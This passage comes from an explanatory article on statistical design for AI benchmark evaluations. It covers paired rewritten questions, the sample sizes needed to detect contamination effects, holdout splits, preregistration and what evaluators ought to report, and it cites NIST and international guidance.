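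Pairing each original question with its own rewrite reduces the number. A hard problem tends to be hard in both versions, so subtracting one result from the other removes most of the variation in difficulty. What remains comes from the questions on which the result changes. If the model scores about 50% on both versions and its result changes on a share *d* of the pairs, the number of pairs needed on each side of the cutoff is:

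*n* ≈ 6,272 × *d*

If the two results were unrelated, *d* would be 0.5 and the required number would again be 3,136. If the result changes on 20% of the pairs, about 1,254 pairs are enough. Heavy rewriting removes much of this advantage. At the 31.4% rate of the MPA updates on MMLU, the evaluator would need about 1,970 pairs.

Pairing makes the interaction more precise, but it doesn't help with the simple gap between old and new questions, because those are different problems.

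The same principle applies when two models answer the same questions. In OpenGameEval, the confidence intervals of all 78 pairs of models overlapped, but when Turkel and colleagues compared the models task by task, 34 pairs differed significantly, and 15 still did after a correction for multiple tests. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, and a paired test is a better way to compare them. ISED uses overlapping intervals to suggest that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may give no reason to prefer one model, which may be right for 100 questions.

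Evaluators also need separate questions for choosing prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for this and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. An evaluator who applied this split to 3,136 questions per cell would keep only about 630 to 940 per cell, and could reliably detect a difference-in-differences no smaller than about 9 to 11 points.

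### What to report

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's document builds on that draft but leaves out how to build new evaluations and how to interpret results. Exposure and question-generation method become confounded at those stages, so evaluators need to report more than the document covers.

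A report should state when each source first appeared, and when and how each question was written. It should name the exact version of any model that wrote, filtered or graded questions, and include the prompts. It should also give the share of sources and questions that the evaluator rejected, because if that share changes between years, the later questions may differ from the earlier ones even with the same writer and prompt.

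For each tested model, readers need to know the version, the settings, the company that hosted it, the stated training cutoff and whether it had web access. Web access matters because an AI agent can find solutions online during the test, even when the benchmark is newer than the model. NIST distinguishes this from contamination of training data.

The scores for each cell should appear separately, with confidence intervals and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting how much scores vary when a question changes form but not substance. Using the earlier example, a report might give these invented results for 1,300 pairs of questions on each side of the cutoff:

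| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 71% | 66% |
| After the cutoff | 62% | 61% |
| Drop | 9 points | 5 points |

If the result changed on 20% of the pairs, the interaction would be 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 7.4. Readers could then see that exposure probably helped with the original wording but that the size of the benefit is uncertain, which they couldn't learn from a single average of 65%.

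Evaluators should also choose the main comparison before they see the results. Two question types, two writers and five ways to define the periods before and after the cutoff give 20 possible gaps. If the tests were independent and no real effect existed, the chance of finding at least one gap significant at the 5% level would be about 64%. The International Network regards preregistration as best practice and describes it as agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before work with the tested model begins.

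Evaluators have to keep some details private to protect the anchor set, but they can still publish how the private questions were made, how many there are, how often people solved them and which developers' services have received them. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters more when outsiders can't inspect the questions.
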